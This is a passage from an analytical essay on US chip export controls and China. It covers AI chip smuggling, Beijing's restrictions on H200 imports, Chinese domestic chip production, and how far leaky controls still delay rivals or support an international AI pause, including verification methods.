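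where G is the profit and L is the value he puts on avoiding punishment. He should therefore go ahead if L is less than three times G, which for the 27 servers means less than $11.4 million to $22.8 million before costs. Many people would refuse to risk years in prison for that, but a trade needs only a few who accept. The real chance of conviction is probably lower than 25 per cent. Epoch's detection rate measures the share of smuggled chips that someone has noticed, and a broker whose shipments attract attention may still avoid trial, as Chang has so far.

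US authorities have had little money for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Private profit is thus enough to explain why brokers smuggle chips, even without an order from Beijing. The state may still direct some of the trade. Prosecutors allege that Lui sold servers to the Chinese government, and C4ADS found buyers with government and military ties. But a public university can buy a few chips for its own laboratory without any national plan, and a ministry can buy from smugglers without organising them. Neither the Lui indictment, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, nor the Super Micro charges identify anything like the Soviet commission that directed the collection of Western technology.

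The Straits Times reports that the Justice Department is conducting an espionage investigation into Megaspeed's founder, whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Public evidence has not yet shown whether that suspicion is right. China's government has chosen not to ban the resale of smuggled chips, but it could have made that choice to help its AI companies without being involved in the smuggling.

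## Does the Chinese state want foreign chips as much as Chinese companies do?

While brokers were smuggling controlled chips into China, the Chinese government was keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell there. In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that cites two unnamed people for the number. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is equally fast, so these chips amounted to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in through the end of 2025.

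Chinese companies badly wanted foreign chips. The government also wanted the country to have more compute, but it preferred Chinese factories to supply it and accepted a shortage to achieve that. In 2026 those factories were still making only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

### The H20 and the H200

By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. They paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the roughly $35,000 per chip that Earthmade agreed to pay for its H100 servers. This comparison slightly overstates the premium, because the H20 has a lot of memory and runs finished models better than you would expect from its speed.

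Washington lifted its restriction on H20 sales to China in July 2025, and Beijing then imposed its own restriction on H20 imports. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, Beijing also stopped China's biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China, and claimed that Chinese chips were now as capable.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that followed in January: shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's shipments to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export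 Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce Department official's testimony to Congress, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February.

Several reports said China had approved imports of the chips, but few purchases followed. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says China reportedly agreed in January to import several hundred thousand chips. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) described Beijing's approval as complete, and Nvidia restarted production. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget reports that they held back after guidance from their own government.

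Beijing relaxed its position somewhat in July, when officials told companies that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should give Chinese chips priority for inference (running finished models). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received 10,000 chips in August, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Washington by then allowed about 100,000 per company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run that many, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance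 and Tencent take deliveries*.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Restricts the H20 | Allows it | H20 sales stop |
| From July 2025 | Allows the H20 | Restricts it | H20 sales do not recover |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Allows the H200, then sets terms | Considers limited imports | None |
| March to July 2026 | Clears ten buyers | Tells buyers to hold back, then offers limited permits | None or very few |
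| August to October 2026 | Licences in place | Approves small batches | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |
| From mid-November 2026 | Licences in place, new limits on renting abroad | Still blocks large imports | Nvidia stops shipping |

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without explanation that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, which fits deliveries of 10,000 to each of several companies. But the 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources reported would have brought in at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in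 Hong Kong as sales, or the sources gave too high a number.

Washington was thus the main obstacle until early 2026, and Beijing was for most of the rest of the year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. It is less clear who was responsible after mid-November. Nvidia announced the halt the day after Washington published the new rule on renting, and its board set up an export compliance committee the same day.

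### Why Beijing kept the chips out

The Chinese government has explained very little of this in public, and its ministries did not answer Reuters' questions in November. Observers infer most of the reasons they give from the government's rules and from what unnamed officials and executives have told reporters.

Security is the reason officials seem to have given most openly. *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, a January article on Patria.cz that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a plan to bar the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using the H200. Officials also reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States, a route Washington had chosen so that it could collect its tariff. The American terms therefore gave Beijing one of its reasons to refuse. But fear of tampering cannot explain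 why Tencent and ByteDance were allowed to train models on the same chips. Private companies also sell computing to state firms and agencies, so the ban would have been easy to evade.

The rules make more sense as a way to protect Chinese chipmakers. The January plan would probably have required companies to buy some Chinese chips for every foreign one, and the July guidance reserved foreign chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest. Both would leave Huawei and its competitors with customers.

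The Chinese government also had good reason to avoid dependence. Washington had cut off the H20 and then restored it within about three months, and if China had built its data centres around the H200, Washington could have cut off that chip too. Refusing may also have been a good bargaining tactic, since Washington offered the H200 only after Beijing had turned down the H20. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Beijing intended this.

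### What the companies wanted

In January Alibaba and ByteDance each told Nvidia that they wanted more than 200,000 H200s. When they couldn't get them, they turned to weaker chips, joining Tencent in ordering more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American rules and have a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, even though Washington was willing to license the H200. Chinese policy was therefore responsible for part of the grey market's profit, and some brokers were evading Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's.

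The companies also rented chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that foreign data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the compute available to Chinese firms. When Washington restricted these rentals in November, the developer Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

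A company that releases a model six months late loses customers straight away. If China becomes too dependent on Nvidia, the harm comes later and affects everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay more for a worse chip to prevent it. A government can take the longer view. But some companies also stand to gain if Chinese chips improve. Alibaba designs chips through its unit T-Head, ByteDance is developing its own, and Tencent has invested in the chipmaker Enflame.

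Evidence of smuggling therefore shows mainly what Chinese companies want. The Chinese government refused controlled chips when the United States offered them, whereas on the sceptic's argument a state with a strong incentive to get foreign chips would have accepted. However, the United States offered only an older model, and China might have accepted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The refusal is also not evidence that the Chinese government doesn't want compute, which it has pursued mainly by expanding domestic production.

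### What it takes to make an AI chip

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. Printing smaller features lets them fit more circuits on a chip. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the only company that sells them, the Dutch firm ASML, is barred from selling them to China. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use the older deep ultraviolet light and expose the finest layers several times. It can make 7-nanometre-class chips that way, a generation that its Taiwanese competitor TSMC introduced in 2018. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, says that controls on equipment have kept SMIC stuck at that level.

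Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC does from similar processes. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei processor, by JP Morgan's estimate, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC.

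The United States has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. This memory sits in stacks next to the processor, and without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's supply.

### How much China produces

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of them. The table compares estimates of Huawei's output, measured in total computing power. The last row is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as cited by the Hudson Institute.

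| Estimate | Compared with | Year | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, on very generous assumptions | Nvidia | 2025 | 5% |
| CFR, on very generous assumptions | Nvidia | 2026 | 4% |
| CFR, on very generous assumptions | Nvidia | 2027 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, with foreign memory | Nvidia | 2026 | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, with Chinese memory only | Nvidia | Through 2028 | About 1% |
| Institute for Progress | United States | 2026 | 1–2% |

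CFR and the Hudson Institute both want strict controls, but Epoch AI's result is similar to theirs. The percentages leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers. One of them, Cambricon, is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, but it competes with Huawei for memory and for SMIC's production lines (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. A B300 does roughly the work of 2.5 H100s, so this is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If Reuters' number is right, the chips waiting in Hong Kong had 1.5 to 4 times as much compute as Huawei's expected output for the year.

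Researchers disagree about what limits production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, in 2026, including some it already had. If each wafer held 60 dies and only 24 worked, Huawei would need about 67,000 wafers, or little more than a month of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if only six worked, it would need about four and a half months. Either SMIC's usable capacity is much smaller than SemiAnalysis estimates, or something else is limiting Huawei's production.

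Epoch AI thinks memory is the main constraint for now, and expects Chinese memory production to close much of the gap by 2030. SMIC's capacity also matters, since phone makers and other chip designers want the same advanced production lines. SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips, according to The Straits Times. By September, Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components, Inc. Russia reports.

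Official figures for SMIC's total output can mislead because most of its capacity is for older kinds of chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts that capacity at the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. Advanced lines use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SemiAnalysis's 60,000 advanced wafers are only about 12 per cent of the total.

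Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system can match a leading Nvidia system on some measures, but it costs about $8 million and uses more of the scarce processors. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, although leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

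### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Much of this domestic production has depended on foreign suppliers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of American rules. TSMC had failed to check its customer. RAND estimates that the dies' combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

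Samsung reportedly shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China before controls took effect, according to Wccftech's *China's AI accelerator industry is nothing without access to foreign HBM*. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.4 million of them if Huawei got every stack. Once this stock runs out, China will have to rely on smuggled memory and its own makers. Huawei has designed memory with the Chinese company CXMT, but outsiders don't know how fast CXMT can increase production.

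Some Chinese chip designers were also still placing orders with TSMC in 2026. After the November rule closed the procedure they had used, TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and steered these companies towards much older processes, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

Huawei is paying Chinese companies to develop lithography machines and urging SMIC to use them. Citing the *Financial Times*, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the companies' leading machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light, has lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. So the machine doesn't yet free China from foreign suppliers.

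### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

A laser produces extreme ultraviolet light by striking tiny drops of molten tin, turning them into a hot gas that glows at the right wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and direct the light with very precise mirrors. If the light is too weak, the machine prints wafers too slowly for factory use.

In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source at a fair and said it produces more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The true gap is probably larger, because ASML measures power after mirrors have collected the light and some of it has been lost. Langdao says its 1,000-watt laser converts more than 2 per cent of its energy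 into usable light, which gives about 20 watts at the glowing gas, before those losses. Langdao did not switch the prototype on at the fair, and nobody else has checked its figures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

Langdao expects to sell the source in three to five years. But a lithography machine also needs mirrors, moving stages and control systems, and experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a workable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China is publicizing its progress partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. He said China had announced a simpler lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. Another expert said state-funded projects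 need to show results and attract new money. South Korea's large chip companies compete with China's, which could bias experts there, but these doubts match the power figures.

Huawei is working on this too. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. He also described ways to get more out of existing machines, such as by arranging circuits so that signals travel shorter distances. Huawei hopes that by 2031 these methods will let it pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process would.

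### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* makes the common argument that the controls have backfired, because China greatly increased its chip research and investment after the United States began restricting sales. It also takes China's willingness to turn away Nvidia as a sign of faith in its own chips. ASML's finance chief argued in October that a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment would push China to build its own equipment, but ASML would lose sales if the bill passed. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he saw the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves".

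The argument is sound for controls on finished chips. Such a ban works like a very high tariff, because it gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Within weeks of the November rule, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, originally at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), to Chinese suppliers. But The Straits Times also reports that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will probably slow, and that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, so extra money will mostly raise prices until the factories expand.

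Controls on machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they make it harder to build those factories. If Washington had banned only finished chips and let SMIC buy any machine it wanted, China would probably now be much closer to self-sufficiency. The low output figures suggest that, so far, the shortage of machines and memory has slowed China more than the ban on finished chips has sped it up.

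China was also pursuing self-sufficiency long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it launched an industrial plan, Made in China 2025. A second fund in 2019 had about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion, 69 per cent more than the second. The larger second increase is some sign that spending sped up after 2022, but three funds are very few data points, and they measure investment, not research. China was also under American pressure before 2022, since Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. Counts of Chinese patents would help even less, because local governments paid companies for years to file them, and a patent doesn't show that a factory can make the product.

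The performance of individual chips has risen steadily, with no obvious jump after the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the speed of both Chinese and other chips has grown exponentially since 2017. The leading Western chip was about ten times as fast as the leading Chinese one in 2018 and about three times as fast when Epoch made the comparison. Much of that progress could have happened without the controls. Some of the dies in the Chinese chip Epoch used, Huawei's 910C, came from TSMC, so the narrower gap partly reflects Taiwanese manufacturing. The Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's lead at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027.

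Nobody can observe how China would have acted without controls, but other industries give a rough idea. China came to dominate solar panels and electric-car batteries without an American embargo, so its government would probably have backed chipmakers heavily in any case. But Chinese technology companies would have kept buying mainly from Nvidia if both governments had let them, and Huawei would have had less money and fewer users to learn from. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* credits the American controls with helping Huawei become a prominent supplier.

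Even if controls speed up domestic production, China can remain worse off for years. Suppose it gets 100 units of compute a year, ten of them made domestically, and that without controls both domestic production and imports would grow by 30 per cent a year. Controls then end all imports, and domestic production grows by 60 per cent a year instead. China is immediately self-sufficient, but with a tenth of its former supply, and it needs about eleven years to reach the supply it would have had without controls. If 30 of the 100 units had been made domestically at the start, it would need about six. These numbers are invented, and they leave out smuggling and renting, which would reduce the early loss.

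Beijing, as well as Washington, protects Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. In the second half of 2025 and for most of 2026, American rules allowed the H20 or the H200 into China, but Beijing kept most of these chips out.

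## What remains of the case for restricting AI chips if determined buyers get round the controls?

Smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of the compute in China, and Chinese companies have rented additional compute abroad. A uranium control that leaked this badly would have failed, since a state needs only enough material for one bomb to become a nuclear power. A chip control that leaks can still achieve something, but how much depends on whether its purpose is to stay ahead of China, to keep dangerous AI systems from weaker states and groups, or to enforce an international limit on AI.

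### How chips differ from uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to make and that governments can control. The comparison fits some properties better than others.

A control that stops only half of the AI chips still has some effect, because compute has no threshold like the one for fissile material, where a state with nine-tenths of what it needs for a first bomb still cannot build one.

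The ease of copying a trained model complicates the case for restricting chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a dangerous enough model is like building a first bomb, except that anyone who gets the files then has the model too.

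AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Belfield reports that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Governments can therefore watch production closely, but they lose this advantage once the chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a few large distributors pass chips on to many small resellers around the world.

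A large data centre is harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant, and much harder to hide than a crate of servers being shipped to it. Belfield thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Infrared cameras can detect a data centre's heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), but power use alone cannot show whether the machines are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

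Chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear, whereas uranium stays useful to a bomb-maker indefinitely. Belfield therefore considers chips hard to stockpile, and controls on them can still work even if they failed in the past.

AI chips are harder to control than uranium because they are easier to replace. The main substitute for highly enriched uranium is plutonium, which is also scarce. A developer short of AI chips can use more chips of a weaker kind, rent chips abroad, find algorithms that need fewer calculations, or copy a rival's model.

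### How far ending smuggling would set China back

Some simple assumptions give a rough idea of what a better control would achieve. Suppose that smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, that the total doubles every year, and that nothing replaces the smuggled chips if the supply ends. Of every 100 units of compute, about 67 would remain, so China would have less by a factor of 1.5. The delay is the time it takes to grow by that factor:

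log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 years, or about seven months

Halving the smuggling would leave about 83 units, a reduction by a factor of 1.2. At one doubling a year, that equals log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 years of growth, or about three months. The table also shows the shares implied by the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips.

| Smuggled share of China's compute | Delay from ending smuggling | Delay from halving it |
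|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 33% | 7.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 57% | 14.6 months | 5.8 months |

If China's compute doubled every six months instead, every delay would be half as long. The full delay would also take years to appear, because the chips already in China would keep working. If smuggling stopped today, China would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, five months after two, and six after three.

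If Chinese or legally imported chips replaced half of the missing ones, the delay would fall from seven months to three. Renting compute abroad also shortens it. If foreign data centres supply 30 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies use, as Hutong Research estimates, smuggled chips supply only about 23 per cent, and losing them would set the companies back by less than five months. Losing the rented compute would set them back by about six months, so enforcing the November rule on renting could matter more than another crackdown on smuggling. Losing both would set them back by about thirteen months.

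Better algorithms could shorten the delay further. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls three- to 60-fold each year. At the low end, a country whose compute also doubles each year increases its effective compute sixfold, and closes a 1.5-fold gap in under three months. At the high end, closing the gap takes about a month.

But researchers find better algorithms partly through experiments, which need chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a country that lost a third of its research compute would advance about 18 per cent more slowly while the shortage lasted. A few months is therefore a safer estimate of the initial delay than seven months, but a lasting shortage would add to that delay.

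### Keeping a lead over China

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates of the gap are similar in size but differ on whether it is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects the centre of having a political agenda, and notes that an index by the independent company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. More recently, Epoch put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind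 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Some reports describe the United States and China as nearly equal in AI. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives a difference of 2.7 per cent between their top models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent and calls that the lowest on record.

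A small difference in scores can represent months of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A 3 per cent difference is therefore between four and five points, or about four months of progress. Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

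The gap between the United States and China is different from the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The two gaps are easy to confuse because the best open models have been Chinese since December 2024 (*The ATOM Report*, 2026). If an American company released a better open model, the gap between open and closed models would shrink, but China would be no closer to the United States. Tom's Hardware warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but it starts from Mozilla's estimate for open models, so its figure is weak evidence about the gap between the two countries.

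We also can't tell how much of China's lag comes from the chip controls, partly because American AI companies attract far more money. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) gives annual private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But in the same months, American companies were making their models harder to copy, which could also have slowed Chinese developers.

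Copying may explain why China is only months behind with so much less compute, and chip controls do little to stop it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on this. In Gan's model the lagging country initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work, but this figure follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it.

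A lead in compute can survive a good deal of circumvention. Epoch estimates that smuggling raised China's share of the world's compute from about 5.5 to about 8.5 per cent by the end of 2025. Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so smuggling would have had to be more than ten times as large for China to match the United States. Each smuggled shipment shortens the lead slightly, so controls that stop only some shipments still preserve part of it.

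Those months would be especially valuable if the United States wanted to slow down for safety reasons. Gan's model starts with a rival six months behind. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. A rival with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These times depend on assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but they suggest that restricting chips could give a cautious leader more time even if it can't stop rivals from copying.

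### Keeping dangerous systems from weaker states and groups

The gap between open and closed models is the more useful measure for this purpose, because a group without a data centre can still download an open model. Since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025.

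Chip controls can make it very hard for a weak state or a criminal group to train a leading model itself. For now, they can do this despite quite a lot of smuggling, because a group with a few hundred chips is far short of 10,000. Better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, 1,000 would be enough after about four years at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, and after little more than a year at the fastest. Several known smuggling cases have involved more than 1,000 chips.

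Once someone releases a dangerous model, almost any circumvention can defeat chip controls, because a handful of chips would be enough to run the model and governments could hardly track every handful. Ansari adds that fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. A small group could therefore change what the model does as well as use it.

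Restricting China's chips may still delay such groups indirectly. As long as the best open models are Chinese, a shortage of compute in China would postpone their release for everyone who relies on them. But an American or European company could end the delay by releasing a comparable open model, so decisions about what to release matter more here than the supply of chips.

### Enforcing an international limit or pause

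Barnett describes an agreement that would forbid training above a set amount of compute and bring all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models. The absolute number of chips outside the system would matter, because a single hidden training run could break the agreement. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be enough for six to 66 simultaneous runs if each used 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

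These chips belong to many owners, so a large training run would require collecting them or linking them over long distances. Linking them is becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers on different continents, though leading models are much larger. A government could also seize or buy the chips. Smuggled chips leave few records for inspectors to follow, so even smuggling that shortens the United States' lead by only a few months could make a later agreement very hard to verify.

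Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement could tolerate small amounts of unregistered compute, because those would not be enough to train the most powerful models. The limit is therefore somewhere below what one forbidden training run needs, and that amount will fall as algorithms improve. A hidden stock of old chips would become more dangerous each year of a pause, whereas in a race old chips lose value because competitors have faster ones. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" for AI and would have an expert panel keep lowering the permitted amount. Barnett would also restrict research into more efficient training.

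Gan estimates how long two rivals could keep up such a pause. In the model, a rival that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so it needs more inspection. After about 19 months, the necessary inspection costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values assigned to each government, so the dates are only illustrations.

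In Gan's example, inspectors can deter cheating with only a 32 per cent chance of discovering it in time. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce that to one time in twenty, inspection would have to be almost eight times as intensive, far more than either country in the example would pay for. A pause meant to prevent a catastrophe would therefore need much cheaper inspection than one meant only to make cheating not worth the risk.

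### Proposals for making evasion harder

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that followed the safety rules of a new International AI Agency, as the treaty ties nuclear exports to IAEA inspections. They would give every advanced chip an identity number, record each transfer, and hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip went missing. A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips, and its old ones would soon be out of date.

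In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small and insignificant. Epoch's later estimate makes that view hard to defend for China. Belfield also suggests that the registry could start with reports from six large companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Those reports would not cover server builders such as Super Micro, or the small resellers that many smugglers buy from.

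Checks on the chips could help fill this gap. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can reply to correctly, and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds if the chip is 2,500 kilometres away. If a chip that is supposed to be near the server takes that long to reply, it is probably somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The non-working replicas that inspectors were allegedly shown in the Super Micro case could not have replied.

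The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep them disconnected afterwards. Barnett would therefore require new chips to work only while they continuously prove their location. This would not affect older chips that smugglers have already delivered.

Avellar and Grunewald would combine location checks with video calls and visits when something looks wrong. They also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a buyer had diverted a fifth of its chips, a request for ten would reveal at least one missing chip about 89 per cent of the time. They argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. That argument is convincing for brokers but less so for a government that wants to break a pause.

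Hardware guarantees would control what a chip does as well as where it is. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a second processor inside a sealed case monitors the AI chip, can enforce limits on its use, and can disable it if someone opens the case. They suggest testing about one device in a thousand very thoroughly. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, and would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000. Such testing helps against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but much less against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

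Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed. A reliable meter on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so it is unlikely to be ready before the early 2030s. Ansari thinks a treaty could work even if such devices can be broken, provided that tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find. Even a powerful state could not open and alter thousands of chips one by one.

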